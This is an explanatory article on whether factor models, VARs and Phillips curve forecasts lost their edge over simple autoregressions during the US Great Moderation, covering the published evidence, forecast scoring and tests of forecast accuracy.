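# Do sophisticated forecasting models beat simple autoregressions when the economy is stable?

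## What was the Great Moderation, and what does it mean to beat a simple benchmark?

The Great Moderation was a period from roughly 1984 to 2007 when output growth and inflation in the United States fluctuated much less than they had before. In *The Great Moderation* (2004), a speech he gave as a Federal Reserve governor, Ben Bernanke cited work by the economists Olivier Blanchard and John Simon, who found that the standard deviation of quarterly output growth had fallen by half since the mid-1980s, and that of quarterly inflation by about two thirds. Most other large industrial economies became more stable at about the same time.

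Forecasters made smaller mistakes in these years, but models that draw on many variables or on economic theory lost much of their lead over forecasts that use only a series' own past.

### The size and dates of the calm

Stock and Watson (2003), in *Has the Business Cycle Changed and Why?*, measured the change in volatility across 168 quarterly series. The standard deviation of four-quarter GDP growth was 2.0 percentage points in the 1960s, 2.7 in the 1970s, 2.6 in the 1980s and 1.5 from 1990 to 2001. When the sample is split at 1984, the later standard deviation is 0.59 times the earlier one for GDP growth, 0.62 for employment growth and 0.48 for the annual change in inflation. Some series were exceptions, such as changes in the ten-year Treasury bond rate, which were slightly more volatile after 1984 than before.

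Two teams working independently dated the start of the Great Moderation to the first quarter of 1984. Kim and Nelson (1999), in *Has The U.S. Economy Become More Stable?*, fitted a model in which the economy switches between booms and recessions. They found that this quarter was the most likely date for a break towards stability, and that the gap between growth rates in booms and recessions had narrowed. McConnell and Perez Quiros (2000), in *Output Fluctuations in the United States*, reached the same date with different statistical tests. In their data, the variance of GDP growth up to 1983 was more than four times the variance afterwards. They found no further break between 1953 and 1983, which counts against the idea that the economy only returned to normal in 1984 after a turbulent decade. The exact quarter is less certain than this agreement suggests, because Stock and Watson's 67% confidence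 interval for the break runs from late 1982 to the third quarter of 1985. Blanchard and Simon thought that volatility had declined gradually over a longer period, but Stock and Watson judged that a sharp break fits the evidence better.

The end date is mostly a convention. Hakkio uses 1984 to mid-2007 in *The Great Moderation*, an essay for the Federal Reserve's history website, and notes that economists have not agreed on exact dates. The financial crisis raised volatility, but apparently not permanently. In *Is the Great Moderation Over?*, Clark (2009) expected occasional shifts between high and low volatility, "with low volatility the norm". Economists writing on VoxEU tested GDP growth through 2013 and found the 1984 break but no new one with the 2007–09 recession. In *Switching Macroeconomic Growth and Volatility*, Doz, Ferrara and Pionnier (2025) conclude that both that recession and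 the pandemic raised volatility only temporarily.

Economists usually give three explanations for the calm. The first is better policy, mainly a Federal Reserve that responded more firmly and predictably to inflation. That response may also have removed some of the patterns that forecasters used to exploit. The second is structural change, such as tighter inventory management, deeper financial markets and the shift from manufacturing to services, which may have helped the economy absorb shocks. The third is good luck, meaning that shocks such as jumps in oil prices became smaller or rarer. Stock and Watson credited policy with 10–25% of the decline in volatility and attributed most of the rest to smaller shocks, with many caveats. Bernanke gave policy a larger role.

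### The simple benchmarks

An autoregression (AR) forecasts a series from a weighted sum of its own recent values. The version with one past value, an AR(1), is

yₜ₊₁ = c + φyₜ + eₜ₊₁

where y is the series, c and φ are numbers that the forecaster estimates from past data, and e is the part of next period's value that the equation cannot foresee. McConnell and Perez Quiros fitted this equation to quarterly US GDP growth from 1953 to 1999 and got c = 0.50 and φ = 0.34. After a quarter of 2% growth, the forecast for the next quarter is 0.50 + 0.34 × 2 = 1.18%. For the quarter after that it is 0.90%, and it soon settles near 0.76%, the average that the equation implies. So an autoregression for growth is mostly a forecast of a return to the average, with a little momentum at the start.

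An AR(4) uses the last four values:

yₜ₊₁ = c + φ₁yₜ + φ₂yₜ₋₁ + φ₃yₜ₋₂ + φ₄yₜ₋₃ + eₜ₊₁

An autoregression with a fixed number of past values is a common benchmark. Stock and Watson used one in *A Comparison of Linear and Nonlinear Univariate Models* to judge 49 forecasting methods on 215 monthly US series. Other researchers let a statistical criterion choose the number of past values, so the length of "the AR benchmark" can differ between studies and even between dates within a study.

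Naive forecasts have no estimated dynamics. The best known is the random walk, which uses today's value as the forecast for every future date: ŷₜ₊ₕ = yₜ, where h is the number of periods ahead. For output, the name can mislead because the random walk may apply to either the level or the growth rate. D'Agostino, Giannone and Surico (2009), in *(Un)Predictability and Macroeconomic Stability*, apply a random walk with drift to the *level* of industrial production, which means forecasting that growth will equal its average over the past ten years. A random walk in the *growth rate* would instead repeat the latest growth figure, giving a very different forecast after a bad quarter.

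For inflation a popular rule is "same as the last four quarters", which Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian used in 2001 against more elaborate inflation models:

forecast of average inflation over the next year = (πₜ + πₜ₋₁ + πₜ₋₂ + πₜ₋₃) / 4

Here π is quarterly inflation at an annual rate. If the last four readings were 2, 3, 3 and 4%, the forecast for the coming year is 3%.

### The richer models

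A factor model condenses many series into a few common factors, usually weighted averages that track most of their joint movement, and adds those factors to an autoregression. D'Agostino and colleagues extracted their factors from 131 monthly series. This lets a forecaster use all 131 without estimating a separate coefficient for each.

A vector autoregression (VAR) forecasts several series jointly, each from its own past values and those of the others. With four lags, a VAR with three variables has 39 coefficients, and one with twenty variables has 1,620. A Bayesian VAR restrains the estimates by starting from prior beliefs, typically that most coefficients are close to zero, and departing from them only as far as the data justify.

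A Phillips curve forecast adds unemployment or another measure of economic activity to past inflation, on the theory that prices rise faster when the economy is strong. Stock and Watson (2007), in *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?*, predicted the change in inflation from its own past changes, the unemployment rate and recent changes in unemployment. Without the unemployment terms, their model is an autoregression, so comparing the two versions shows what unemployment adds to the forecast.

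A dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model starts from economic theory. In the model, households choose how much to spend and work, firms set prices, the central bank sets interest rates, and random shocks disturb all of these decisions. The economist works out how the economy evolves as a result, and the theory limits which patterns in the data the model can fit.

### Scoring a forecast

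The usual score is the mean squared forecast error (MSFE). For P forecasts,

MSFE = (1/P) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

The square root of the MSFE, the RMSFE, is in the same units as the series, so it gives the size of a typical forecast error. The relative MSFE is the model's MSFE divided by the benchmark's, and a value below one means the model did better.

Suppose a model misses growth in four successive quarters by 1, −1, 2 and 0 points. The squared errors add up to 6, so its MSFE is 1.5. A benchmark that misses by 2, −1, 2 and 1 has an MSFE of 2.5, so the relative MSFE is 0.6. The RMSFEs are 1.22 and 1.58, and their ratio is 0.77. The same forecasts are therefore 40% better or 23% better, depending on which ratio one quotes. The two are easy to confuse. In their 2007 paper, Stock and Watson write that a forecast using capacity utilization had a root mean squared error 45% below the benchmark's,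 but that percentage comes from a ratio of MSFEs, 0.55, and the root mean squared error was about 26% lower.

The choice of benchmark can matter even more. D'Agostino and colleagues forecast inflation in the price index for consumer spending twelve months ahead for 1985–2002. Relative to a random walk, their factor model had an MSFE of 1.27 and their autoregression 1.37. The factor model's MSFE was about 7% lower than the autoregression's but 27% higher than the random walk's, so the model would look successful if it were compared only with the autoregression.

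No one simple rule is always the hardest to beat. In Stock and Watson's tests, the four-quarter rule's MSFE a year ahead was 1.06 times the autoregression's in 1970–83 and 0.89 times in 1984–2004, so an inflation model that tied with the autoregression at that horizon in the later period would have lost to the four-quarter rule. One quarter ahead, the rule did much worse than the autoregression in both periods (1.95 and 1.22 times its MSFE). *Has U.S. Inflation Really Become Harder to Forecast?* questions the use of an ordinary autoregression as the benchmark. Phillips curve forecasts become less accurate relative to an ordinary autoregression after the mid-1980s, but their accuracy hardly changes relative to a "noncausal" one, in which inflation may depend on its future as well as its past values.

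### Testing on past data

Nearly all of the evidence comes from pseudo-out-of-sample tests, which simulate the forecasts a model would have made in the past. For a forecast dated 1975, the researcher estimates the equation using only data up to 1975, makes the forecast and records the error. The researcher then moves forward one period and repeats the procedure, including the choice of how many past values to use. This guards against a model seeming accurate because its coefficients were estimated on the same data it is predicting.

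Researchers have to decide how far back the estimation data should go. An expanding window uses all the data since a fixed start for every forecast. Stock and Watson's 2007 tests use data starting in 1960 to produce forecasts from 1970 to 2004, so the 1970s still influence their last coefficients. A rolling window uses only the most recent data, which is ten years in D'Agostino and colleagues' tests. It adapts when the economy changes, but its estimates are noisier because they use fewer observations, and this problem is worse for a model with many coefficients.

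The forecast horizon is how far ahead the forecast is made. To forecast a year ahead, a forecaster can apply a one-quarter equation four times, feeding each forecast into the next, or estimate a separate "direct" equation that links the coming year to what is known today. Stock and Watson chose direct equations for their 215 monthly series, partly because these limit the error that results when the one-month equation is wrong. Results at one horizon may not hold at another, as the four-quarter rule showed.

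Finally, statistical agencies revise their figures, sometimes for years. A test on revised data gives the model information that nobody had when the forecast would have been made. Stock and Watson's 2007 paper uses the figures as they stood in May 2005 for every forecast, including those dated 1970. When D'Agostino and colleagues compared naive forecasts with the Federal Reserve's, they based the naive forecasts on real-time data, meaning the figures available to the Fed when it made its predictions.

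### Is the difference more than luck?

A relative MSFE of 0.9 may come from a better model or from a few fortunate quarters. The standard check is a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. For each date, subtract the benchmark's squared error from the model's and call the result dₜ. If the two methods are equally accurate, these differences should average zero in the long run. The statistic divides their actual average, d̄, by an estimate of its own standard error:

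DM = d̄ / √(V/P), with V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γₕ₋₁)

In the formula, γ₀ is the variance of d, and γₖ is the covariance of d with its value k periods earlier. The covariances matter because forecasts for overlapping periods are affected by the same surprises. One oil shock causes errors in several consecutive year-ahead forecasts, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of non-overlapping forecasts. If the two forecasts are equally accurate, DM roughly follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, so a value beyond ±1.96 rejects equal accuracy at the 5% level.

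In the four-quarter example above, the differences are −3, 0, 0 and −1. Their average is −1, their variance is 1.5, and DM is −1.63. Four forecasts are far too few for the normal approximation, but even if it held, the 40% reduction in MSFE would not be statistically significant.

The test measures how reliable a difference is, not how large it is. When D'Agostino and colleagues forecast industrial production six months ahead for 1971–84, their factor model's MSFE was 0.49 of the naive forecast's, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level. For producer prices three months ahead in 1985–2002, an average of many small models had a ratio of 0.99, a trivial gain, yet it was significant at 5%. So a finding of "no significant difference" does not establish that two methods are equally good, particularly in samples of a decade or two. Stock and Watson put the standard error of year-ahead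 relative MSFEs between 0.05 and 0.20.

The normal approximation can fail when the richer model contains the benchmark as a special case and the estimation window keeps expanding, because the two forecasts converge. D'Agostino and colleagues chose rolling windows partly to avoid this. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) showed that in small samples with long forecast horizons, the estimate of V is often negative, which leaves the statistic undefined.

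### Absolute and relative accuracy

Stock and Watson wrote in 2007 that inflation had become "both harder and easier to forecast, depending on one's point of view". Their year-ahead forecasts of inflation in the GDP price index illustrate this. The Phillips curve here uses the unemployment rate, and its RMSFEs are calculated from the other figures.

| | 1970–83 | 1984–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregression, RMSFE (percentage points) | 1.89 | 0.62 |
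| Phillips curve, RMSFE (percentage points) | 1.77 | 0.75 |
| Phillips curve, MSFE relative to the autoregression | 0.88 | 1.48 |

The Phillips curve's typical error fell by more than half, but the autoregression's fell by two thirds, so the Phillips curve went from an MSFE 12% below the benchmark's to one 48% above it. Someone who used only the Phillips curve throughout could reasonably have thought that it was working better than ever. A central bank can use the first two rows to judge how wrong its inflation forecast may be, and the third to judge whether including unemployment improved the forecast.

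An average over the whole period can hide a change in relative accuracy, because the large errors of the volatile years dominate the mean squared forecast error (MSFE). When D'Agostino and colleagues forecast consumer price inflation twelve months ahead, the factor model's MSFE was 0.60 times the random walk's over the full sample, from the early 1970s to 2003. The ratio was 0.44 up to 1984 and 1.32 from 1985.

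## Did richer statistical models lose their advantage after the mid-1980s?

After the mid-1980s, richer models mostly lost their advantage in forecasts a year ahead. For the next month or quarter, they kept a small part of it, and a plain average of many small models remained slightly more accurate than the autoregression even when the economy was stable.

### The evidence from 131 US series

D'Agostino and colleagues ran the most directly relevant test. They forecast nine of their 131 monthly series, which cover 1959–2003: producer prices, consumer prices, the price index for consumer spending, personal income, industrial production, the unemployment rate, payroll employment, the three-month Treasury bill rate and the ten-year Treasury bond rate. They forecast growth in income, production and employment. For prices they forecast the change in annual inflation, and for unemployment and interest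 rates the change in the rate itself. The forecasts were for one, three, six and twelve months ahead and used a ten-year rolling window.

An autoregression, a factor model and a pooled forecast were each compared with a random walk. The factor model added three factors to the autoregression. The pooled forecast was the simple average of 130 slightly different forecasts, each made by adding one of the other 130 series to the autoregression. It therefore used all the data, while each equation had only a few coefficients to estimate.

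The published ratios compare each model with the random walk, so they do not directly show whether the richer models beat the autoregression. Dividing the factor model's ratio by the autoregression's cancels out the random walk and gives the factor model's MSFE relative to the autoregression's. The last column of this table, which we calculated from the published figures, does this for forecasts twelve months ahead. The other columns show MSFEs relative to the random walk.

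| Series | Period | Autoregression | Factor model | Pooled forecast | Factor model ÷ autoregression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 1971–84 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| | 1985–2002 | 0.98 | 1.22 | 0.97 | 1.24 |
| Consumer prices | 1971–84 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| | 1985–2002 | 1.22 | 1.32 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| Unemployment rate | 1971–84 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| | 1985–2002 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
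| Payroll employment | 1971–84 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| | 1985–2002 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 1.24 |

Before 1985 the factor model's MSFE was between 40% and 55% below the autoregression's. After 1985 it was 24% higher than the autoregression's for industrial production and employment, 8% higher for consumer prices and about the same for unemployment.

As with the Phillips curve, the autoregression's errors shrank more than the factor model's. For growth in industrial production over the coming year, the factor model's RMSFE fell from about 4.3 percentage points to 3.7, while the autoregression's fell from 6.4 to 3.3.

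D'Agostino and colleagues tested 132 models at the one-year horizon (the 130 small ones, the factor model and the pool), and most lost their lead over the random walk for consumer prices and industrial production. Excluding the two interest rates, the factor model beat the random walk by a statistically significant margin in 19 of 28 combinations of series and horizon before 1985, and in 8 of 28 afterwards. In a 2007 version of the paper, they identified the predictors that had stopped working. The main one for real activity was the term spread, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. For inflation, they were measures of economic activity, especially housing. The researchers found a similar decline in forecasts by Federal Reserve staff and private forecasters, and concluded that changed relationships between the variables contributed more to it than smaller shocks did.

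### Where richer models kept an edge

The one-year horizon is the least favourable to the factor model. Across the seven price and activity series and all four horizons, its MSFE was lower than the autoregression's in all 28 cases before 1985. After 1985 it was lower in 16, equal in one and higher in 11. One month ahead, the factor model still beat the autoregression in the later period for six of the seven series, by 2% to 11%. We calculated these comparisons, like the others with the autoregression in this part, from the published ratios.

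Payroll employment was the exception at one month, remaining easy to forecast from its own past. Three months ahead, the autoregression's MSFE was 0.60 of the random walk's in 1971–84 and 0.31 in 1985–2002, so its advantage over the random walk grew during the Great Moderation. The factor model did worse than the autoregression, with an MSFE 7% higher at one month and 24% higher at twelve.

Unemployment is the clearest case in which other series continued to help. After 1985 the factor model's MSFE was 11% to 13% below the autoregression's at horizons of one, three and six months, and 3% below at twelve months. The earlier gain was much larger, at 34% for three months and 44% for six.

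After 1985, the factor model's mean squared forecast error for the consumer spending price index was 6% to 8% lower than the autoregression's at every horizon. At three and six months, this gain was almost the same as before. But at six and twelve months, the random walk was more accurate than either model.

The pooled forecast held up best. Its MSFE was below the autoregression's in all 28 cases after 1985, although by only 1% to 8%, compared with 3% to 26% before. The same recessions and oil shocks affect several series and horizons, so the 28 cases are far from independent. The significance tests also compared each method with the random walk and not with the autoregression, so they don't show whether margins this small are more than luck. Still, the pool, which averages 130 small equations, lost less of its advantage when conditions changed than a factor model that summarizes the same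 data in three factors.

Interest rates followed a different pattern. After 1985, the factor model did worse than the autoregression for both rates at every horizon, but the pooled forecast of the Treasury bill rate one month ahead improved relative to the random walk, with its relative MSFE falling from 0.95 to 0.81. The paper suggests that the Federal Reserve had become more systematic and better at explaining itself, which would make short-term interest rates easier to predict from recent data.

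### When did the advantage disappear?

D'Agostino and colleagues split their sample at 1985 because other researchers had dated the Great Moderation to the mid-1980s. That split makes sense for comparing calm and turbulent years, but it cannot show when the change happened. Rossi and Sekhposyan (2007), in *Has models' forecasting performance for US output growth and inflation changed*, also objected that nobody had tested whether the difference between the two periods was more than sampling variation. They published the finished study in 2010 as *Have economic models' forecasting performance for US output growth and inflation changed*.

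The Diebold–Mariano test is poorly suited to detecting a lost advantage because it measures the average difference in accuracy over the whole sample. If a model beats the benchmark for ten years and then loses to it by the same amount for ten years, the average difference is zero. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu, in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, show that when relative accuracy drifts over time, the test almost never finds a difference when the average difference is zero, and it can also miss real differences.

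Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, designed the fluctuation test for this situation. It works as follows.

1. Start from the Diebold–Mariano differences dₜ, which are negative at dates when the richer model was more accurate.
2. Choose a window of m forecasts, and add up the values of d inside the window centred on each date.
3. Divide each sum by √m and by σ̂, where σ̂² is an estimate of the long-run variance of d over the whole sample (the V of the Diebold–Mariano formula).
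4. Plot the results over time and compare the path with two horizontal boundary lines, one above zero and one below.

In symbols, the value plotted for date t is

Fₜ = (1 / (σ̂√m)) × Σ dⱼ, summed over the m forecasts around t

Each point is close to a Diebold–Mariano statistic for one window. The boundary lines are further apart than ±1.96 because the researcher examines many windows, and some will show large differences in accuracy by chance. The lines' positions depend on the window's length relative to the whole run of forecasts. If the two methods were equally accurate at every date, the path would cross a line only rarely, such as in 5% of samples. A path that crosses the lower line in the 1970s therefore shows that the richer model was better then, even if it was no better on average.

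Suppose there are 240 monthly forecasts, and the richer model's squared error is on average 1 lower than the autoregression's in the first 120 and 1 higher in the last 120, with σ̂ equal to 2. The Diebold–Mariano statistic is zero because the two halves cancel. With a window of 120 months, the fluctuation path begins at −120 / (2 × √120), or about −5.5, and ends at about +5.5, far outside the boundaries at both ends.

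A model that was always better by a steady margin would also cross the boundary, so a crossing does not by itself prove that relative accuracy changed. Giacomini and Rossi therefore also propose the one-time reversal test, which checks whether relative accuracy shifted at a single date and estimates that date.

Breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change, as *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi, 2021) explains. Checking whether the coefficients of the forecasting equation changed therefore does not settle whether richer models lost their advantage. *Model Selection and Forecast Comparison in Unstable Environments* (Giacomini and Rossi, 2007) gives an example. In one of its simulated economies, every coefficient stayed constant and only the size of the shocks fell, yet the worse of two imperfect models became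 the better one halfway through.

Rossi and Sekhposyan applied both tests to forecasts of US industrial production growth and consumer price inflation twelve months ahead, made from 1970 to 2005. Their benchmark was an autoregression, and each richer model added one other series to it, such as an interest rate, a money measure or capacity utilization (the share of factory capacity in use). They used a 120-month window.

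Over the whole period, several predictors forecast output better on average than the autoregression did, including the term spread, stock prices and the unemployment gap (the deviation of unemployment from its trend). Almost all of this success came early. The federal funds rate (the Fed's main policy rate) and the term spread were useful in the mid-to-late 1970s but not afterwards, and growth in M2 (a broad measure of money) was useful until about 1980. Capacity utilization and unemployment remained useful for longer.

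The one-time reversal test places most of the change before the Great Moderation began. A break could be dated in 23 of 52 output models, always between July 1975 and October 1977. It falls in May 1976 for the federal funds rate and July 1976 for the term spread. A break could be dated in only 8 inflation models, and 5 of those breaks are in 1984, including the one for capacity utilization in August. The inflation results therefore fit the idea that the calm and the loss of predictability arrived together, but the evidence comes from few models. For inflation, the predictors as a group were also weaker to begin with, and the term spread never beat the autoregression.

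The output dates are harder to reconcile with the idea that the Great Moderation removed the advantage. If the term spread stopped being useful around 1976, eight years before volatility fell, then lower volatility cannot have been the original cause. Perhaps these predictors gained most of their lead in the deep recession of 1973–75, and the test placed the break at the end of that episode. Averages for 1971–84, like those in the table above, would then suggest a lasting advantage when most of it came from a few years. The two studies also need not agree on dates, because one uses single-predictor models and the other uses a factor model with 131 series.

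Data revisions affect the details more than the conclusion. Repeating the output tests with real-time data weakened the early advantage of most predictors, and over the full period the federal funds rate and M2 were no longer significantly better than the autoregression. The unemployment gap did better, and its estimated break moved from early 1976 to October 1984.

More seriously, the fluctuation test assumes that d varies by about the same amount throughout, but it varied less during the Great Moderation. The estimate σ̂ averages the large errors of the 1970s and the small ones of the 1990s, so it is too small for the 1970s and too large for the 1990s. Chance differences in the 1970s can then look significant, while real but modest differences in the 1990s may go unnoticed. *Robust Inference under Time-Varying Volatility* (Demetrescu, Hanck and Kruse, 2021) corrects for this with a "wild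 bootstrap", which repeatedly multiplies the observed differences by random numbers that average zero. This removes any systematic advantage but keeps the timing of calm and turbulent spells, so the simulated paths show how far a path can stray by luck alone. The correction made a large difference to which results were significant for forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters for 1969–2017. The survey's advantage still shrank in the 1980s, and from the middle of that decade it was no more accurate than its simple competitors, with some signs of a recovery for inflation around 2000. Rossi and Sekhposyan's exact significance levels are therefore uncertain, but an early advantage also disappears in a test that allows for changing volatility.

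### Other countries

All of these tests use US data, and the international evidence is thinner. *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set* (Stock and Watson, 2004) uses quarterly data for 1959–1999 and up to 73 predictors per country. Forecasts from individual predictors were unstable over time and across countries, and on average they did worse than an autoregression. Combined forecasts often did better than the autoregression. The simplest combinations, such as the mean, were the most successful. They take little account of each forecast's recent performance.

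This agrees with the American finding that pooling is more reliable than any one predictor. It also suggests that the trouble with single predictors was not specific to the United States or to the Federal Reserve's policies after 1979. It is not evidence that richer models lost their lead everywhere in the mid-1980s, because Stock and Watson describe predictors that succeed in one place or period and fail in another.

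In the euro area, by contrast, Giacomini and Rossi found that the fit of a well-known DSGE model improved relative to vector autoregressions during the 1990s. But they measured how well the models fit the data used to estimate them, and vector autoregressions are themselves richer than simple autoregressions, so the result does not show that either model could beat a simple autoregression at forecasting.

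### Forecast ranges

Forecasters may also want to know how far off a forecast could be, and central banks publish "fan charts" that show a range of likely outcomes. A model can produce a poor central forecast and a good range, or the reverse. During the Great Moderation, models estimated on data from the 1960s and 1970s produced ranges that were too wide, because the large shocks of those decades no longer occurred.

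Clark (2011), in *Real-Time Density Forecasts From Bayesian Vector Autoregressions With Stochastic Volatility*, measured how much this mattered and whether a model could adapt. The working-paper version, *Real-Time Density Forecasts from VARs with Stochastic Volatility* (2009), sets out the details. Clark forecast US GDP growth, unemployment, inflation and the federal funds rate from 1985 to the third quarter of 2008, using real-time data for growth and inflation. The main model was a Bayesian VAR with two unusual features. It used a survey of long-run inflation expectations as the trend for inflation and interest rates, and it pulled long-run forecasts towards plausible values, such as 3% for GDP growth. To this Clark added stochastic volatility, which means that the size of the shocks can change from quarter to quarter:

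log λₜ = log λₜ₋₁ + νₜ

λ is the variance of a shock and ν is a random change. If recent shocks have been small, the model's estimate of λ falls and its forecast ranges narrow.

Autoregressions with constant volatility produced one-quarter-ahead ranges that were much too wide. Ranges meant to contain the outcome 70% of the time did so in 86% to 95% of quarters, depending on the variable. Using only the latest 20 years of data helped the VARs somewhat, but their ranges still contained up to 90% of outcomes. With stochastic volatility, the autoregressions' ranges contained 65% to 73% of outcomes and the VAR's 71% to 79%. The ranges for the federal funds rate remained the most clearly too wide.

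The VAR's central forecasts were also better than the results for factor models might suggest. With stochastic volatility and a 20-year window, its RMSFE two years ahead was 31% below the autoregression's for unemployment and 22% below for the federal funds rate, both statistically significant differences. It was 14% below for GDP growth, which was not significant, and only 2% below for inflation, where the benchmark was the average of the last four quarters. One quarter ahead, the VAR was 6% worse for growth and 4% worse for inflation. For a VAR without the special features, the RMSFE for inflation two years ahead was 79% above the benchmark's. So the long-run information and the restraint on the forecasts mattered more than having several variables in the model.

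Clark then scored each model's joint probability forecast for all four variables, using a score that is lower when the model gave a higher probability to what actually happened. One quarter ahead, adding stochastic volatility lowered the autoregressions' score from 9.23 to 7.60 and the VAR's from 8.53 to 7.35. Most of the gain therefore came from allowing the size of the shocks to change, which a simple autoregression can do too. The VAR's remaining lead was larger at longer horizons, and Clark thinks this is because the VAR better captures how the four variables move together. The two models scored about the same on each variable separately.

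## Why did economic activity stop helping to forecast inflation?

Economic activity stopped helping to forecast inflation largely because inflation itself began to behave differently. In the 1970s and early 1980s, a rise in inflation tended to last, and the unemployment rate helped somewhat to predict inflation. After 1984 most quarterly changes soon reversed, so an average of recent readings was already close to the best forecast possible from past inflation. That left less for measures of economic activity to explain, and the equations that used them forecast poorly after the change. Economists still disagree about whether the Phillips curve helps when unemployment is unusually high or low.

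### The "same as last year" rule

By the 1990s, most Phillips curve forecasts linked unemployment to the *change* in inflation. The textbook version is

inflation over the next year − inflation over the past year = α + βuₜ + error

where u is the unemployment rate and β is negative. Inflation holds steady when u equals −α/β, a level that economists call the NAIRU, short for "non-accelerating inflation rate of unemployment". Clement (2001), in *The Magic's Gone*, an article for the Minneapolis Fed, gives the figures for 1960–83. Inflation held steady at about 6% unemployment, and unemployment of 4% pointed to a rise in inflation of one percentage point over the following year. On data for 1984–99, the same 4% pointed to a rise of only a quarter of a point.

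Atkeson and Ohanian (2001), in *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?*, tested Phillips curves against the rule that inflation over the next year will equal inflation over the past year. They tried the textbook equation, a version with several past values of unemployment and inflation, and a version that replaced unemployment with an index of 85 activity indicators. Across 264 specifications, which differed in price index, predictor and number of past values, the Phillips curve's RMSFE for 1984–99 was between 0.99 and 1.94 times the rule's. The forecasts did no better than a coin flip at predicting whether inflation would rise or fall. Atkeson and Ohanian concluded that the search for another forecasting model of this kind "should be abandoned".

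The textbook equation was unstable. In a 2002 San Francisco Fed letter, estimates of its coefficient on unemployment, β, ranged from −1.17 to +0.05 across successive 15-year windows of data. A positive value would mean that low unemployment leads to falling inflation.

Economists had already noticed that Phillips curve forecasts were losing their advantage, but they had mostly compared them with an autoregression. In a 1999 study, Stock and Watson found that the RMSFE of an unemployment-based forecast was 0.89 times the autoregression's in 1970–83 and 1.01 times in 1984–96, so the two were about equally accurate in the later period. Atkeson and Ohanian's rule beat both the autoregression and the Phillips curve.

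### Which activity measures failed?

In Stock and Watson's 2007 tests, the unemployment Phillips curve forecast inflation a year ahead better than the autoregression in 1970–83, but in 1984–2004 its mean squared forecast error was 1.48 times the autoregression's. Other activity measures followed much the same pattern. Between the two periods, the ratio rose from 0.79 to 1.35 for capacity utilization, from 0.93 to 1.23 for GDP growth and from 0.98 to 1.31 for building permits. The change in building permits came closest to being an exception, roughly matching the autoregression in both periods.

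Allowing the NAIRU to drift did not improve the forecasts, even though a forecaster who assumes a NAIRU of 6% when it has fallen to 5% will predict too little inflation. After 1984, an equation that used only changes in unemployment, and so needed no fixed NAIRU, had a ratio of 1.83. One that measured unemployment against its own slow-moving trend had a ratio of 1.84.

The failure was milder at shorter horizons. One quarter ahead, the unemployment Phillips curve's MSFE after 1984 was still only 0.95 times the autoregression's. Two years ahead, that ratio rose from 0.61 to 1.78, although the sample contains few separate two-year periods.

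### Inflation as a trend plus noise

Stock and Watson looked for the cause in inflation itself. They described each quarter's inflation as the sum of a trend and noise:

πₜ = τₜ + ηₜ

τₜ = τₜ₋₁ + εₜ

The trend is τ. The transitory shock η affects inflation for only one quarter, as a one-off jump in fuel prices might. The trend shock ε moves inflation to a new level, where it stays until the next trend shock. Because future shocks are unpredictable, the best forecast for every future quarter is today's trend. But forecasters see only π, so they have to judge how much of its latest movement belongs to the trend.

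That judgement depends on the relative sizes of the two kinds of shock. The change in inflation from one quarter to the next is

Δπₜ = εₜ + ηₜ − ηₜ₋₁

A transitory shock raises inflation in one quarter and drops out in the next, so successive changes tend to have opposite signs. The same process can take a simpler form, with one shock, a, and one coefficient, θ:

Δπₜ = aₜ − θaₜ₋₁

The two forms must imply the same variance for Δπ and the same covariance between one change and the next. Writing σ² for the variance of each shock, this requires

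σ²ε + 2σ²η = (1 + θ²)σ²a

σ²η = θσ²a

Substituting the second line into the first gives σ²ε = (1 − θ)²σ²a, and dividing this by the second line gives

(1 − θ)² / θ = σ²ε / σ²η

So θ is close to zero when trend shocks dominate and close to one when noise dominates.

The published estimates satisfy this equation. For 1960–83, θ was 0.275, which makes the left side 1.91. The standard deviations of the trend and transitory shocks were 0.914 and 0.662 percentage points, and the ratio of their squares is also 1.91. For 1984–2004, θ was 0.656 and the standard deviations were 0.259 and 0.610, so both sides are 0.18. The variance of the trend shocks therefore fell from nearly twice that of the transitory shocks to less than a fifth of it. Almost all of this change came from the trend shocks, because the transitory shocks hardly shrank.

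This also explains why year-ahead forecast errors became so much smaller. In 1960–83, the model implies an MSFE of 1.99, with 1.57 from trend shocks during the coming year, 0.32 from uncertainty about today's trend and 0.11 from transitory shocks. In 1984–2004, the total is 0.35, with 0.13 from trend shocks, 0.13 from uncertainty about today's trend and 0.09 from transitory shocks. Lasting shifts in inflation caused most of the error in the earlier period, and a useful predictor such as unemployment could help most by forecasting those shifts.

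A change in monetary policy is the obvious explanation for a steadier trend, but Stock and Watson did not test it and warned that other causes were possible.

### Why the rule worked after 1984 but not before

In the trend-plus-noise model, the estimate of today's trend is a weighted average of all past inflation, with weights that shrink by the factor θ for each quarter further back:

forecast = (1 − θ)(πₜ + θπₜ₋₁ + θ²πₜ₋₂ + θ³πₜ₋₃ + …)

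These weights follow directly from the formula. Stock and Watson compared them with the weights in Atkeson and Ohanian's rule. They used θ = 0.25 and θ = 0.65, roughly the values for the earlier and later periods.

| | Latest quarter | One quarter earlier | Two earlier | Three earlier | All before that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| θ = 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
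| Four-quarter rule | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Suppose inflation has been 2% for years and then jumps to 4% in the latest quarter. With θ = 0.25, the forecast is 2 + 0.75 × 2 = 3.5%. With θ = 0.65, it is 2.7%, and the four-quarter rule gives 2.5%. In the 1970s such a jump usually lasted, and a forecaster who averaged it with the previous three quarters would have reacted too slowly. After 1984 such jumps were mostly noise, so averaging was the right response.

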